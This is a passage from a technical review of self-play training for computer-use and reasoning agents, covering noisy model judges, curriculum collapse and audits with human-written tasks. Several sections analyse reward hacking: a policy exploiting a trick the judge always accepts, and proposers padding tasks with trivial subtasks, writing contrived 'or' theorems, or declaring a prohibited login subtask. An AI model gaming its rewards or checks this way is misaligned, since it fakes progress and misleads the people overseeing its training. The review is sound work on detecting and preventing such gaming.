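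The correction itself may not have caused the improvement. For a single operating system, the formula subtracts one constant from every verdict and divides by another, so it can't change which attempts earn higher rewards. It could matter more in the shared model, because error rates differ between systems and the correction changes how much each system's verdicts count. But the average gain with correction was only 1.6 points in the shared model, against 5.1 in the separate ones. Side effects of the new reward scale or ordinary variation between runs could explain that pattern.

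Under GRPO as described earlier, the correction has no effect on the advantages. If the judge accepts two attempts in a group of eight, the corrected rewards have a mean of 0.1875 and a standard deviation of 0.54. Each accepted attempt gets an advantage of +1.73, the same as with raw verdicts. Cai and colleagues report gains from their corrections in a group-based system, but those gains would require a different normalisation, another kind of correction, or error rates that vary within a group.

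### When the error rates change

The correction also assumes that the error rates stay where the developers measured them. Suppose the policy learns to produce more convincing failures and the FPR rises from 0.1 to 0.5, while the formula still uses the old values. A failed attempt now earns

(0.5 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.5

on average, when it should earn nothing. The paper acknowledges that the judge's error rates may shift as the agent improves.

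The comparison of judges in *Agentic Reward Modeling* gives a more realistic estimate of the problem's size. Suppose developers calibrated the ZeroGUI judge on UI-TARS's attempts, where its TPR is 79% and its FPR is 10%, and then applied it to an agent that fails the way Claude does, where its FPR is 25%. Failures would earn about 0.21 on average. This compares two different agents, so it only suggests what could happen to one agent during training.

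Measuring the rates again would restore the right average rewards, but the judge could still consistently accept one kind of failure. Suppose half of the failures now use a trick that the judge always accepts, and it always rejects the other half. The FPR is 0.5, and with a TPR of 0.9 the updated formula gives a reward of 1.25 for an acceptance and −1.25 for a rejection. Failures average zero, as intended. But an attempt that uses the trick gets 1.25 every time, while a real success averages only 1 because the judge sometimes misses it, so the policy would get more reward by using the trick.

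More accurate calibration by application or type of task would help only if it separated the trick from honest attempts. The correction also becomes unstable when the judge's true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR) are close. With a TPR of 0.6 and an FPR of 0.5, it turns each verdict into a reward of +5 or −5, and a small error in either estimate changes the rewards a lot.

### Why noisy rewards often work anyway

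Research on fixed tasks is more encouraging. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) models training with a judge whose error rates don't change, and concludes that the outcome depends on the sign of TPR − FPR. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of work on noisy rewards, gives the reason in terms of the group average. The average verdict is the judged pass rate. Compared with that, at a true success rate of *s*,

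- a success earns (1 − *s*) × (TPR − FPR) more, and
- a failure earns *s* × (TPR − FPR) less.

Whether training makes successes more common depends on the difference between the judge's true positive rate (TPR, the share of successes it accepts) and its false positive rate (FPR, the share of failures it accepts), not on the FPR alone. If TPR − FPR is positive, successes become more common, and the judge's errors mostly slow training down. If it is negative, failures become more common, and more computing power won't help. *Rate or Fate?* also finds that for the same difference, a high FPR often does more damage than a high rate of missed successes.

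By this reasoning, the judge whose FPR rose to 0.5 would still be useful. The difference between its true and false positive rates falls from 0.8 to 0.4, so the policy would learn more slowly but in the right direction. In the VAGEN comparison, the difference is also well above zero for every judge on both agents. ZeroGUI's is 0.69 on UI-TARS's attempts and 0.63 on Claude's. The two values are close because the judge recognises more of Claude's successes but also accepts more of its failures. A positive difference may explain why agents in SEAgent and similar systems improved despite so many wrong verdicts.

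*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) supports this prediction in experiments with several model families and specified patterns of noise. But the paper also points out that real model judges make errors that are neither uniform nor independent. A policy can learn to exploit a judge's errors only if they follow a pattern, for example if the judge always overlooks an unsaved file.

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studies naturally occurring errors, using programming tasks whose tests accept some faulty programs. The share of false positives fell during training in one model family and stayed flat in two others, even after the researchers doubled the length of training. But close to half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs, concentrated in a predictable set of tasks. The overall rates hid the persistent reward errors on those tasks.

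The same distinction matters for the trick in the example above. The judge accepts 90% of successes and 50% of failures, an overall difference of 0.4. But it always accepts the trick, so the difference between successes and the trick is −0.1, and the policy gets more reward on average from the trick than from succeeding. As the trick replaces other failures, the overall FPR rises towards 1 and the overall difference also becomes negative. Zhou's mathematics judge moved in this direction during training.

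A live proposer could speed this up by writing more tasks whose outcome the judge can't see. None of the experiments on computer-use judges tested this, because they all trained on tasks fixed in advance.

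## How the generated curriculum becomes too easy, repetitive or contrived

A live proposer can also spoil training when the judge makes no mistakes. The tasks may be sound and every verdict right, yet the policy may have nothing left to learn from them. This is curriculum collapse, and it takes four forms:

- Tasks become too easy. If the proposer earns its reward for tasks that are valid, or for tasks that the judge passes, simple tasks are the safest choice. Tasks also become too easy when the policy improves faster than the proposer adjusts.
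- Tasks repeat the same pattern. Reinforcement learning makes whatever earned a reward more frequent, so a template that once had the right difficulty keeps coming back with new names and numbers.
- Tasks become contrived. If the reward depends on how often the policy fails, the proposer can earn more by making tasks long or convoluted, without requiring any new skill.
- The proposer runs out of signal. If the policy either passes or fails every attempt at a task, the proposer earns nothing for it. When this is true of nearly all its tasks, training can't steer it toward better ones.

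### Longer tasks on desktops and phones

The computer-use studies that describe how their tasks change report growing complexity, not a collapse to easy tasks. In *Autonomous Continual Learning for Environment Adaptation of Computer-Use Agents* (2026), instructions get longer with each iteration and the agent takes more steps to complete them. Early tasks involve one object and one skill, and later ones combine several. Sun and colleagues give a similar example in SEAgent, where the tasks progress from a plain rectangle to a green, half-transparent one. For phone agents, example screens in *GSAR* (2026) show the apps' main pages becoming more varied in later rounds, which allows more varied tasks.

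This is weak evidence that the curricula stayed useful. The SEAgent and *GSAR* examples are only illustrations, and length is a poor measure of difficulty. An agent may take more steps because it gets lost, and a task can be long without being instructive. For example, if an agent performs each simple edit correctly 98% of the time, it will complete a task made of 34 such edits about 50% of the time (0.98³⁴). The formulas that favour medium difficulty give this task the highest reward, even though the agent can already do every edit in it.

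A better test would run one saved version of the agent on tasks from every round and check the results with a trusted method. If the agent succeeded more often on tasks from later rounds, the tasks would be getting easier.

### A measured collapse to easy questions

The clearest measured case comes from mathematics. In *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution*, Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2026) ran R-Zero for five iterations with models of four and eight billion parameters. They measured difficulty as R-Zero's filter does, by the share of the policy's ten answers that match the most common one. In their setup, the proposer also earned no difficulty reward when this share was below 30% or above 70%.

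Between the first and second iterations, average agreement rose from 0.50 to 0.86 for the smaller model and from 0.71 to 0.92 for the larger one. The paper calls this number "mean difficulty", but a higher value means easier questions. By the last iteration, only 6.4% of the larger proposer's questions fell inside the band. One of them asks how many batches it takes to bake 60 cookies on five trays that hold 12 each.

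The shift is large and appears at both model sizes, with three runs of each. But agreement can also rise because training makes the policy's answers more uniform, even if the questions stay the same. Huang and colleagues had found that R-Zero's questions got harder over three iterations, based on how often a fixed policy agreed with GPT-4o. The cookie problem suggests that the questions did become easy in these runs, though the agreement figures may overstate the change.

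Dineen and colleagues attribute the collapse to a proposer that settles on templates that satisfy its reward. The figures fit that explanation poorly, because questions outside the band earn no difficulty reward, and by the end more than nine in ten were outside it. The proposer seems more likely to have fallen behind the policy and then lost the signal it needed to catch up. It trains on groups of four questions, and if each question has an independent 6.4% chance of landing in the band, 77% of groups contain no such question. R-Zero's repetition penalty can still give the questions in those groups different rewards, but it provides no information about difficulty.

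Whether a curriculum is too easy also depends on the policy. By the end of its run, the larger model had almost nothing left to learn from the questions, but a weaker model could still learn from them. The researchers took those final questions, kept the ones whose answers GPT-5 mini confirmed, and trained a fresh four-billion-parameter model on them. Its average score rose from 30.1% to 38.2%.

### Blocking words at random

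Vocabulary dropout prevents the proposer from converging on one fixed wording. It blocks a new random 15% or 25% of the proposer's vocabulary before each batch, except for the tokens that the question format requires.

For the larger model, blocking 25% nearly tripled the share of questions in the useful band, to 17.6%. The policy's average across six benchmarks reached 43.8%, compared with 39.4% for ordinary R-Zero and 38.9% before any training. Much of that gain came from small competition tests. On the 2025 AIME, for example, the score rose from 3.3% to 11.1%, or from 3 to 10 correct answers in 90 tries. On MATH500, a larger test, the score fell slightly. For the smaller model, blocking 25% lowered the average from 38.3% to 36.5%, while blocking 15% raised it to 39.3%.

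Dropout also made more of the proposer's answers wrong. By the last iteration, GPT-4.1-mini agreed with 32% of them for the larger model, compared with 38% without dropout. In this version of R-Zero, the policy earns its reward by matching the proposer's answer, so it trains on these errors. Nobody seems to have tried the method on desktop tasks, where randomly blocking words could remove the name of the menu or file that a task is about. Developers would have to exempt such words, even though they account for much of the similarity between tasks.

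### New wording, same problem

R-Zero penalises the proposer for writing questions that share wording with others in the same batch. *R-Diverse* (Li, He et al., 2026) found that this penalty kept falling during training even as the questions became more repetitive. The penalty covers only the current batch, so the proposer can return to questions from earlier ones. It also compares words instead of solutions, so a puzzle about chickens and rabbits counts as different from one about cars and wheels even if both need the same equations.

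Li and colleagues measured repetition across rounds by having GPT-4o compare each new question with the three most similar earlier ones. In R-Zero, the share judged to be duplicates rose from 71% to 84%. Part of that rise would occur with any proposer, since a growing archive of earlier questions offers more chances of a match. But with their own method the share fell from 59% to 53%, although its archive also grew.

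Their method works as follows:

1. A coding model translates each question into a short Python function that solves it, with neutral variable names in place of apples or rabbits.
2. An encoder turns the function into a vector, so that similar procedures end up close together.
3. The proposer pays a penalty if the new vector is close to others in the batch, to its nearest neighbour in the archive, or to the archive as a whole.
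4. The policy trains on a mixture in which about 30% of the questions come from the archive.

After five iterations, R-Diverse's four-billion-parameter model averaged 52.6 on mathematics, while R-Zero had dropped from its peak of 49.1 to 42.9, almost its starting level. R-Diverse reached 49.6 without the archive and 50.5 without the comparison of solutions. Removing only the old questions from the policy's training lowered the average by 1.4 points, so some of the benefit came from practising old material rather than from more varied proposals. At eight billion parameters, R-Diverse finished less than two points above R-Zero's best result.

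The researchers also ran the kind of test that the computer-use studies need. They tested saved policies on 200 questions from each round, with GPT-4o's answers as the reference. The first iteration's policy answered 55% of the first round's questions correctly and 41% of the fifth round's. Since the policy is the same, its improvement can't explain the difference. Ambiguous questions could explain some of it, as with R-Zero's labels.

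On a desktop, the equivalent would be to compare the actions that tasks require, so that "make the rectangle green" and "make the heading red" count as near-duplicates. Li and colleagues acknowledge that code may represent skill poorly in areas that are hard to formalise. Much of the difficulty of computer use is finding the right icon on a crowded screen, and a program that performs the edit would not reflect that difficulty.

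### Theorems that end in chains of "or"

*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen et al., 2026) provides the best evidence on contrived tasks. The experiments use Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. The Lean compiler acts as the judge and accepts a proof only if every step is valid, so false acceptances do not affect the results.

The goal is to solve as many as possible of 3,323 fixed theorems. Three copies of DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model trained for Lean, serve as policy, proposer and "Guide", a frozen model that scores the proposer's problems. Each iteration has four steps:

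1. For every theorem that the policy has not yet proved, the proposer writes a related but simpler problem.
2. The policy makes eight attempts at each original theorem and each new problem, and the compiler checks them.
3. The policy trains on correct proofs of anything it solved in at most half of its attempts.
4. The proposer receives a reward equal to a difficulty score multiplied by the Guide's score.

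The difficulty score is 1 minus the solve rate. It is zero if the policy never succeeds or if the problem is among the easiest 30% of the batch. The Guide rates relevance to the original theorem from 0 to 5, the complexity of the conclusion from 0 to 4, and whether the problem contains unnecessary assumptions (0 or 1). If complexity is 3 or 4, the Guide's score is zero. Otherwise it is

relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy)

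The Guide gives a score of 7 to a problem with relevance 4, a simple conclusion and no unnecessary assumptions. If the policy solves it once in eight attempts, the proposer earns 7/8 × 7, or about 6.1 before normalisation. A convoluted problem with the same solve rate earns nothing. Without the Guide, both problems would earn 7/8.

When the researchers removed the Guide, more than 80% of the proposer's problems eventually had conclusions made up of alternatives joined by "or" (the paper's text gives a final level near 100%), compared with under 10% of the original theorems. Conclusions also grew to nearly ten times the original length. With the Guide, both measures stayed close to those of the original theorems.

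A plausible reason is that an "or" statement is true if any one of its parts is true. Adding parts therefore makes a statement more likely to be provable, but also makes a proof harder to find. The policy then solves the resulting problems occasionally, which is what the difficulty score rewards. Bailey and colleagues don't test this explanation.

The collapse began only after about four million generated attempts, so shorter experiments could miss it. A desktop version might ask the agent to either rename a file, change its colour label, or move it to one of three folders. Each alternative is trivial, but the agent could easily lose track of the instruction.

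### What mattered more than the Guide

Bailey and colleagues compared versions over a long run by fitting a curve to the share of the 3,323 theorems solved so far and using the ceiling it approaches. The baseline is ordinary reinforcement learning on only the original theorems.

| Version | Theorems solved | Generated problems |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | Most; fitted ceiling 67.1% | Similar in form to the originals |
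| No Guide | Slightly fewer; fitted ceiling 65.5% | More of them solvable, but many convoluted |
| Frozen proposer | Fewer than without the Guide, more than the baseline | Soon too easy for the policy |
| No target theorems and no Guide | No more than the baseline | Many solvable, but no help with the originals |
| Full method with CISPO training the policy | Same ceiling as CISPO alone | Nearly all passed every time or failed every time |

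The two ceilings differ by 1.6 points, or about 53 theorems. When the researchers refitted the full method's curve to random halves of its data, the ceiling varied by about 1.1%, and they advise caution about smaller differences. If both ceilings are that uncertain and the errors are independent, the difference between them has a standard deviation of about 1.6 points, as large as the difference itself. Dropping the last 30% of the data moved the ceiling by a similar amount. None of these figures include the variation between training runs. The full method was ahead at every point during training, which favours the Guide. The problems clearly changed, but the benefit of preventing that change is small and uncertain.

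The target theorems appear to matter more. With targets but no Guide, the policy clearly beat the baseline. This advantage disappeared when the proposer wrote theorems on any topic, although many of the problems were suitably difficult. A proposer trained without the Guide also did better than a frozen one, even though its problems became contrived. Freezing the proposer prevents it from exploiting its reward, but the policy then learns all it can from the proposer's problems and stops improving.

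The experiment shows that the Guide can suppress flaws people have already noticed, but not that it would notice new ones. While designing its instructions, the researchers did a long trial run, looked for flaws in the generated problems and told the Guide to mark them down. The final instructions specifically mention chains of "or". The scoring formula also lets a simple problem with no connection to the target theorem score 4 out of 8. Bailey and colleagues expect a frozen Guide to be insufficient for the hardest problems.

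Training without a proof checker can also include a reward for quality. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025) applies self-play to general instructions and reports that a three-billion-parameter Llama model improved more than it did with training on existing data. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a quality reward. Without a proof checker, the same kind of model error can affect both the quality score and the verdict, whereas the Guide's mistakes in Lean could never make a false proof count as correct.

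### A policy whose answers become uniform

The last row of the table shows how the policy can deprive the proposer of the varied outputs it needs. CISPO is a training method that, like GRPO, compares attempts within a group. In these experiments, it quickly reduced the policy's entropy, a measure of how much its outputs vary.

Suppose the policy tries different approaches to a problem and proves it in two of eight attempts. If it later writes nearly the same proof every time, either all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, and the proposer gets zero reward in both cases. With CISPO, most problems ended up at one of these extremes, and the proposer stopped learning. Training the policy only on correct proofs of harder problems kept its entropy stable. The researchers suggest that a group-based method could also work with an added reward for varied output or a penalty for moving too far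 from the original model.

SEAgent's proposer is prompted and has no numerical reward, so it can't lose one in this way. But it would still receive reports in which the agent fails all the hard tasks and passes all the easy ones, and those reports contain little information about where the boundary lies between tasks the agent can and can't do.

### Long tasks in interactive environments

Long tasks make starvation more likely because early policies rarely finish them. *Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026) addresses this in a text-based household, a text-based science laboratory and AppWorld, a set of simulated apps that agents control with code. None of these environments uses screenshots, but their tasks resemble computer use more closely than proving theorems does.

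The proposer explores the environment, then performs the task it is about to propose, which shows that the task is possible. When it completes a meaningful part, it can declare a subtask, and the system records the state of the environment. The final state becomes the check for the whole task, so no model is needed as a judge. The policy receives a reward of 1 for reaching that state. If it fails, its reward is the fraction of subtasks it completed.

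At a 1% success rate, there is an 85% chance that 16 attempts all fail, and reducing that chance below 5% takes 299 attempts. Suppose that completed subtasks also earn rewards, and that failed attempts complete no subtasks half of the time, one 30% of the time and two 20% of the time. The chance that 16 failures all earn the same reward is then about 1 in 65,000. By the end of training in the AppWorld runs, 22% of attempts earned nothing with subtask rewards, compared with 39% without them.

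The larger AppWorld agent completed 59.7% of the test tasks, close to the 62.7% it reached after training on human-written tasks. Without subtasks, it completed 45.8%. Removing the subtasks changes both the tasks and the policy's reward, so the drop doesn't show how much each change contributed.

The proposer can increase its reward by padding tasks with subtasks and apps. It gets up to 1 point for medium difficulty, 0.3 for each subtask and, in AppWorld, 0.3 for each app the task uses. A task that the policy always solves earns 1.5 if it has three subtasks and two apps, which is more than the 1.3 for a task of ideal difficulty with one app and no subtasks. In one published example, the proposer declared logging in to Spotify as a subtask, although its instructions prohibited this, and the filter did not catch it. If the check works as intended, an agent that only logs in would earn a third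 of the full reward on that task.

Liu and colleagues looked for padding by tracing which actions contributed to the final result. With subtask rewards, a larger share of actions contributed. The proposer also wrote more tasks in which a later step uses information from an earlier one, such as looking up an address and then using it to place an order.

But the tasks also became narrower. The average number of different app functions per task fell from 5.9 to 5.2, and the share of tasks that involve several apps fell from 27% to 18%. Tasks narrowed even faster when the proposer was trained without subtask rewards. The reward for using different apps didn't prevent this, perhaps because it counts every app the proposer opens while exploring, whether or not the finished task needs it.

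### What each measurement would miss

The proposer's reward is an unreliable sign of curriculum quality. In *Heterogeneous Co-Evolution Learning for Tool-Efficient Search Agents with Zero Labels* (2026), this reward rose, then declined to a stable positive level. The paper attributes the decline to questions losing their value as the policy learns to answer them, so a falling reward doesn't mean that the proposer has become worse. A high reward can also mislead, because a proposer may earn it by writing contrived problems.

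The other measures have their own gaps:

| Measure | What it would miss |
|---|---|
| Judged pass rate, or agreement among answers | Whether tasks became easier, the policy became more uniform or the judge became more lenient |
| Length of the instruction or number of steps | Padding, repeated easy edits and an agent that wanders |
| Shared wording within a batch | Old tasks that return, and familiar tasks in new words |
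| Distance from earlier tasks in meaning | A new story around the same procedure |
| Number of distinct kinds of task | Tasks that differ only because some are ambiguous or impossible |
| Similarity of solution code | Difficulty in reading the screen or the instruction |
| Number of subtasks | Trivial steps such as logging in |
| Number of tasks with a useful pass rate | Contrived tasks, and tasks unrelated to what the policy should learn |

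Two of these measures, shared wording and distance from earlier questions, stayed flat throughout the collapse in Dineen and colleagues' runs. The collapse was visible in an estimate of the number of distinct kinds of question and in a measure of how much learnable structure the questions contained. Even the learnable-structure measure would probably have missed the problem in Bailey and colleagues' run without target theorems, where the policy had plenty of solvable problems to learn from. Only its results on the original theorems showed that those problems were no use.

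## Using human-written tasks to detect and limit drift

The Lean experiment exposed useless problems because it included a fixed set of theorems that the proposer had not written. Human-written tasks with trusted success checks can do the same for a computer-use agent. Developers can use them in three ways:

| Use | What it protects | How it wears out |
|---|---|---|
| Auditing: measure the policy and the judge, and train on nothing | Knowledge of the true success rate and of the judge's errors | Developers keep adjusting the system in response to the results, until it fits these tasks |
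| Selection: keep the checkpoint (saved version) that scores best | The final model, against a collapse late in training | Repeated selection favours lucky candidates and makes the tasks part of the objective |
| Mixing: train on the tasks, or show them to the proposer | The curriculum, against drifting away from realistic work | The policy memorises the tasks or passes them every time |

The same tasks can't be used for long for training, choosing a checkpoint and final testing, because once the policy has trained on a task, its score on that task no longer shows how it handles unfamiliar work. *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* (Choi, Kaya and colleagues, 2026) used separate data for each: 900 reference bugs for training, 81 programming tasks for choosing a checkpoint and 127 for the final test. Zhou used a hidden answer key only for auditing, so it never affected a reward.

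### An audit step by step

For a computer-use agent, an audit could work like this:

1. Save the current policy, the judge with its prompt, and a sample of recent generated tasks.
2. Run the policy on the held-out human tasks in fresh virtual machines. Keep the screenshots, the actions and the final state of each machine, including its files.
3. Have the judge score every attempt exactly as it does in training.
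4. Run the trusted scripts on the final states. People who can't see either verdict then review the attempts on which script and judge disagree.
5. Count the four combinations of verdict and outcome, and calculate the true success rate, the judged pass rate, the FPR and the TPR.
6. Repeat all this at a later checkpoint with the same tasks.

The TPR and FPR need to be tracked separately because the judge's two kinds of error can cancel out. Suppose the true success rate is 30% at the first checkpoint, with a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 10%. The judged pass rate is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 31%, one point above the true rate. By the second checkpoint, true success has risen to 50% and the FPR has doubled to 20%. The judged pass rate is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 50%, and the gap has disappeared. A team that watched only the gap would conclude that the judge had improved. Averaging over many kinds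 of task can also hide problems, as the broad validation score did in *Survive or Collapse*.

### How many failed attempts an audit needs

Suppose developers want to notice a rise in the FPR from 10% to 20%. The usual standard is a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and an 80% chance of detecting the rise when it is real (the test's power). For two independent samples, each checkpoint needs about

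*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 − 0.1)² = 196

failed attempts. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. A slightly more careful formula gives 199, so 200 is a good working figure. Detecting a rise from 10% to only 15% takes nearly 700.

Only failed attempts count towards a false positive rate (FPR), so an audit needs more attempts as the policy improves. Getting 200 failures takes about 290 attempts when the true success rate is 30%, and 1,000 when it is 80%. A policy that passes 60% of OSWorld's 369 tasks fails about 148, so one run through the whole benchmark doesn't produce 200 failures.

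Repeating the same tasks is a poor way to reach 200 failures, because a judge that misgrades one failed attempt at a task will probably misgrade others. If the 200 failures are four attempts at each of 50 tasks, and the judge's errors on the same task have a correlation of 0.5, they carry as much information as 80 independent failures. The chance of detecting the rise then drops from 80% to about 43%. Frequent audits also raise the chance of at least one false alarm, which is 40% for ten independent comparisons at the 5% level. A team should therefore confirm an alarm on fresh attempts before acting on it.

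Published audits of computer-use judges are often smaller than this. For *ANCHOR* (2026), which generates training data for these agents, people labelled 100 attempts without seeing the verifier's verdicts and agreed with it on 87 (95% interval 79.0% to 92.2%). This is enough to show the verifier is useful, but a second audit of the same size could easily miss a sizeable decline in agreement.

### Errors in the trusted check

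A script that wrongly rejects successes can make a stable judge seem to be getting worse. In one of the cases Cui and colleagues found in OSWorld, the agent added a spreadsheet column at position D, but the script checked only column C.

Suppose that scripts reject 200 attempts, 40 of which actually succeeded, and that the judge accepts 90% of the successes and 10% of the real failures. The judge accepts 36 + 16 = 52 of the 200, so its false positive rate (FPR) appears to be 26% when it is really 10%. A policy that learns unusual but valid methods will push the apparent FPR up further. Having people review only the 52 attempts on which the judge and scripts disagree removes most of the error and takes about a quarter of the work of reviewing all 200.

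Human labels also need checking. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* reports that an expert reviewed 30 web attempts that people had labeled successful and judged eight of them to be failures. In one, the task asked for the item pictured with a desktop screenshot, but the agent found an item pictured with a mobile screenshot.

Using models to reduce human labelling may save less work than expected. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026), two models from different companies labelled 150 attempts using the same written rules. The models disagreed on the verdict or the type of error in 74 of them. Two groups of people reviewed those 74 and a sample of 30 on which the models agreed, so 104 of the 150 attempts still went to human review.

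### Why the generated tasks need human labels too

A judge can be accurate on human-written tasks and still give bad rewards, because the policy trains on generated tasks. *SCALECUA* (Lv, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows how the two kinds of task can differ for a desktop agent. Its pipeline chains tasks that the agent already passes into longer ones and joins their checking scripts. It also splits failed tasks into smaller ones, each with a new script. An audit on ordinary OSWorld tasks would not test any of these scripts.

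Developers need people to label a sample of recent attempts at generated tasks. The reviewers should first decide whether the task is possible and clear, then whether the attempt succeeded. Otherwise, developers can't tell whether a drop in the success rate means that the proposer is writing more impossible tasks or that the policy has become worse.

Sampling accepted and rejected attempts separately ensures that people label enough of each, but the results then need reweighting to match the full set of attempts. Suppose the judge accepts 500 of 1,000 attempts, and people label 100 accepted and 100 rejected ones. They find 40 failures among the accepted attempts and five successes among the rejected ones. Scaled to all 1,000 attempts, that is 200 accepted failures and 475 rejected failures. The FPR is therefore 200/675, or about 30%, while 40% is the share of accepted attempts that failed.

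*CUA-Universe* (2026) describes a large audit of this kind, with 480 accepted and 480 rejected attempts across 16 applications. Three annotators scored them without seeing the judge's scores. Of the accepted attempts, 475 were complete successes and five were partial ones. Of the rejected attempts, 25 were complete successes, so 5.2% of rejections were wrong. The paper mislabels this share as a false-negative rate. If the judge accepted half of all attempts, it would have a TPR of about 95% and an FPR of about 1%, counting partial successes as failures. Those rates are excellent for a judge that filters training data, but a single audit can't show what happens after a policy has trained against it.

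Comparing the judge's FPR on human-written and generated tasks also helps locate the problem. If it rises on both, the policy has probably learned a trick that gets wrong answers past the judge on many kinds of tasks. If it rises only on the generated tasks, the proposer may have shifted toward tasks that the judge misgrades. Running an old policy on the new tasks would help confirm this, because any extra judging errors would come from the tasks.

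### Agent S4: validation tasks that only select

*Evolving Agent Interfaces* (Agashe, Yang et al., 2026) uses human-written computer tasks only for selection. Its system, Agent S4, improves a repository of code and notes that helps its model, Qwen3.8-27B, operate software, and leaves the model's weights unchanged. For example, the repository lets the model read a whole mailbox in one call instead of clicking through the messages.

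For OSWorld V2, a newer benchmark with 108 tasks, the search works as follows:

1. The model attempts 30 synthetic tasks with the current repository. Nobody grades these attempts.
2. A "meta-agent" reads the recorded attempts and writes a revised repository, or combines two earlier ones.
3. The model attempts 15 official tasks with the new repository, and the benchmark's evaluators score the results.
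4. Those scores influence which repositories the meta-agent will revise next. The meta-agent never sees the 15 tasks, the attempts or the scores.

After 30 revisions, the researchers keep the repository that fully solved the most validation tasks. Hiding the tasks prevents the meta-agent from writing code for them directly, but the search still favours repositories that happen to suit those 15 tasks.

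Chance affects scores a lot with so few tasks. If 31 repositories (the original and 30 revisions) all had a true success rate of 60%, there would be a 95% chance that at least one scored 80% or higher on its first try. In a separate search on ScienceBoard, a benchmark of scientific software, the researchers repeatedly re-tested the three leading repositories. Two early leaders each scored 73.3% at first, but their averages fell to 60.0% and 66.7% after a second test. The final winner averaged 71.7% over four tests.

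On all 169 ScienceBoard tasks, the selected repository solved 99 and the original repository 93. Evolution produced a smaller gain on OSWorld V2, where the selected repository solved 23 tasks (21.3%), against 21 with the original repository and 17 with none. The paper's headline comparison is with a different agent setup that solved only 5.6%, so most of that improvement came before evolution started. The final scores also include the 15 validation tasks, and the search chose the repository that did best on them, so the two extra tasks could both come from that set. Scores on the other 93 tasks would show whether they do.

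*Trace Evolution Bench* (2026) uses separate tasks for selecting agents and measuring them. A revised agent replaces the current one only if it does at least as well on validation tasks. The paper then measures the accepted agent on a third set of tasks, which is never used to revise or select agents.

### A-Evolve: when the internal score stopped tracking the target

Selection can also reveal drift if the developers compare an internal score with an external one. *A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated system that trained a 30-billion-parameter model for a public logic-puzzle competition. In each round, eight AI workers tried different training recipes, and a meta-agent used their results to write the next round's search plan. The workers had an internal development score, and the competition's leaderboard provided the external one.

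| Round | Internal score | Leaderboard score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting recipe | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

In round 3, the workers concentrated on equation puzzles, the weakest category, and raised its internal score from about 0.65 to as much as 0.82, but the leaderboard score barely moved. When the system gave equations less weight, their internal score fell but the leaderboard score did not. The meta-agent then switched from seeking higher internal scores to seeking changes that would improve the leaderboard score, even if they lowered the internal score.

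The loop was less independent than Shi and colleagues suggest when they present this as its discovery. The meta-agent already had fixed instructions to treat the leaderboard as authoritative and the difference between the scores as a warning. It usefully identified which category had become misleading, but it could do so only because people had provided an outside measurement and told it which score to rely on.

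The system also consulted the leaderboard every round, so 0.86 is a score on a selection set, not an independent test. The evidence comes from a single campaign, in which the leaderboard score rose by only 0.01 after the change of plan. That campaign had no live proposer or model judge like those in SEAgent. A similar study of a computer-use loop would compare the judged pass rate with the true success rate on human-written tasks.

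### Mixing human examples into training

The evidence on mixing comes from mathematics, general question answering and code. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, modified R-Zero to use a small number of questions from WebInstruct, a collection of 232,000 questions and answers. Their system, R-Few, uses them in two places:

- The proposer sees between zero and five of the questions as examples before it writes a new one. With none, it works as in R-Zero.
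- The policy trains on both human and generated questions, keeping those of medium difficulty. Human questions receive extra weight.

The human questions come with known answers. Mixing them in therefore also supplies some rewards that don't depend on the policy's own majority vote.

| Training | Human examples | Average, 4 billion parameters | Average, 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 41.9 | 49.9 |
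| R-Zero | 0 | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| R-Few, 1% of WebInstruct | about 2,300 | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few, 5% of WebInstruct | about 11,600 | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| General-Reasoner | 232,000 | 54.3 | 56.0 |

At the larger size, R-Few did slightly better than General-Reasoner, which trained on the full collection, but at the smaller size it was 3.6 points behind. The number of different word pairs in R-Zero's questions fell sharply during the first 50 steps, then recovered mainly because the questions became much longer. R-Few's questions remained stable in length and variety.

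These results don't show how much of the gain came from the human data, because the ablations never removed only the human examples. R-Few also gave the proposer a warm-up stage and changed how the policy's questions were selected. Removing either one lowered the larger model's mathematics score by 1.9 points. But the choice of examples affected what the model learned, since questions from one subject usually helped most in that subject. Developers could, for instance, use spreadsheet examples to direct a desktop curriculum towards spreadsheet work.

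Choi and colleagues applied a similar idea to code repair. One model inserts a bug into a working program and then, in its other role, tries to fix it. Unit tests, rather than a fallible model judge, determine whether the program works. Even so, the fix rate on realistic bugs rose early in training and later fell, most clearly for bugs that people had written or edited. The tests could confirm that a program was broken, but they could not check whether the bug was one a person would introduce.

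To limit drift, they replace some generated bugs with reference bugs during training and give the proposer a higher reward if its edit resembles the reference edits, as measured by a code-embedding model. Half of the 900 references came from people writing bugs or editing a model's faulty code. The rest were unedited mistakes by two language models.

| Training | Average fix rate |
|---|---|
| None | 25.8% |
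| Plain self-play | 29.1% |
| Self-play with reference bugs mixed in | 29.5% |
| Self-play with the similarity reward | 30.9% |
| Both | 36.1% |

Neither part improved results much on its own. Mixing the same references into training with a frozen proposer reached only about 27.9%, so the gain needed a proposer that could adapt. Most of the improvement over plain self-play was on mistakes made by language models. On human-written bugs, the fix rate rose from 63.7% to 65.0%, a difference of fewer than two tasks out of 127. When all the references came from people, that rate reached 67.5%, but the overall average was lower, at 34.4%. The references steer the curriculum towards whatever they contain, so a set that omits part of the agent's real work may leave that part unprotected against drift.

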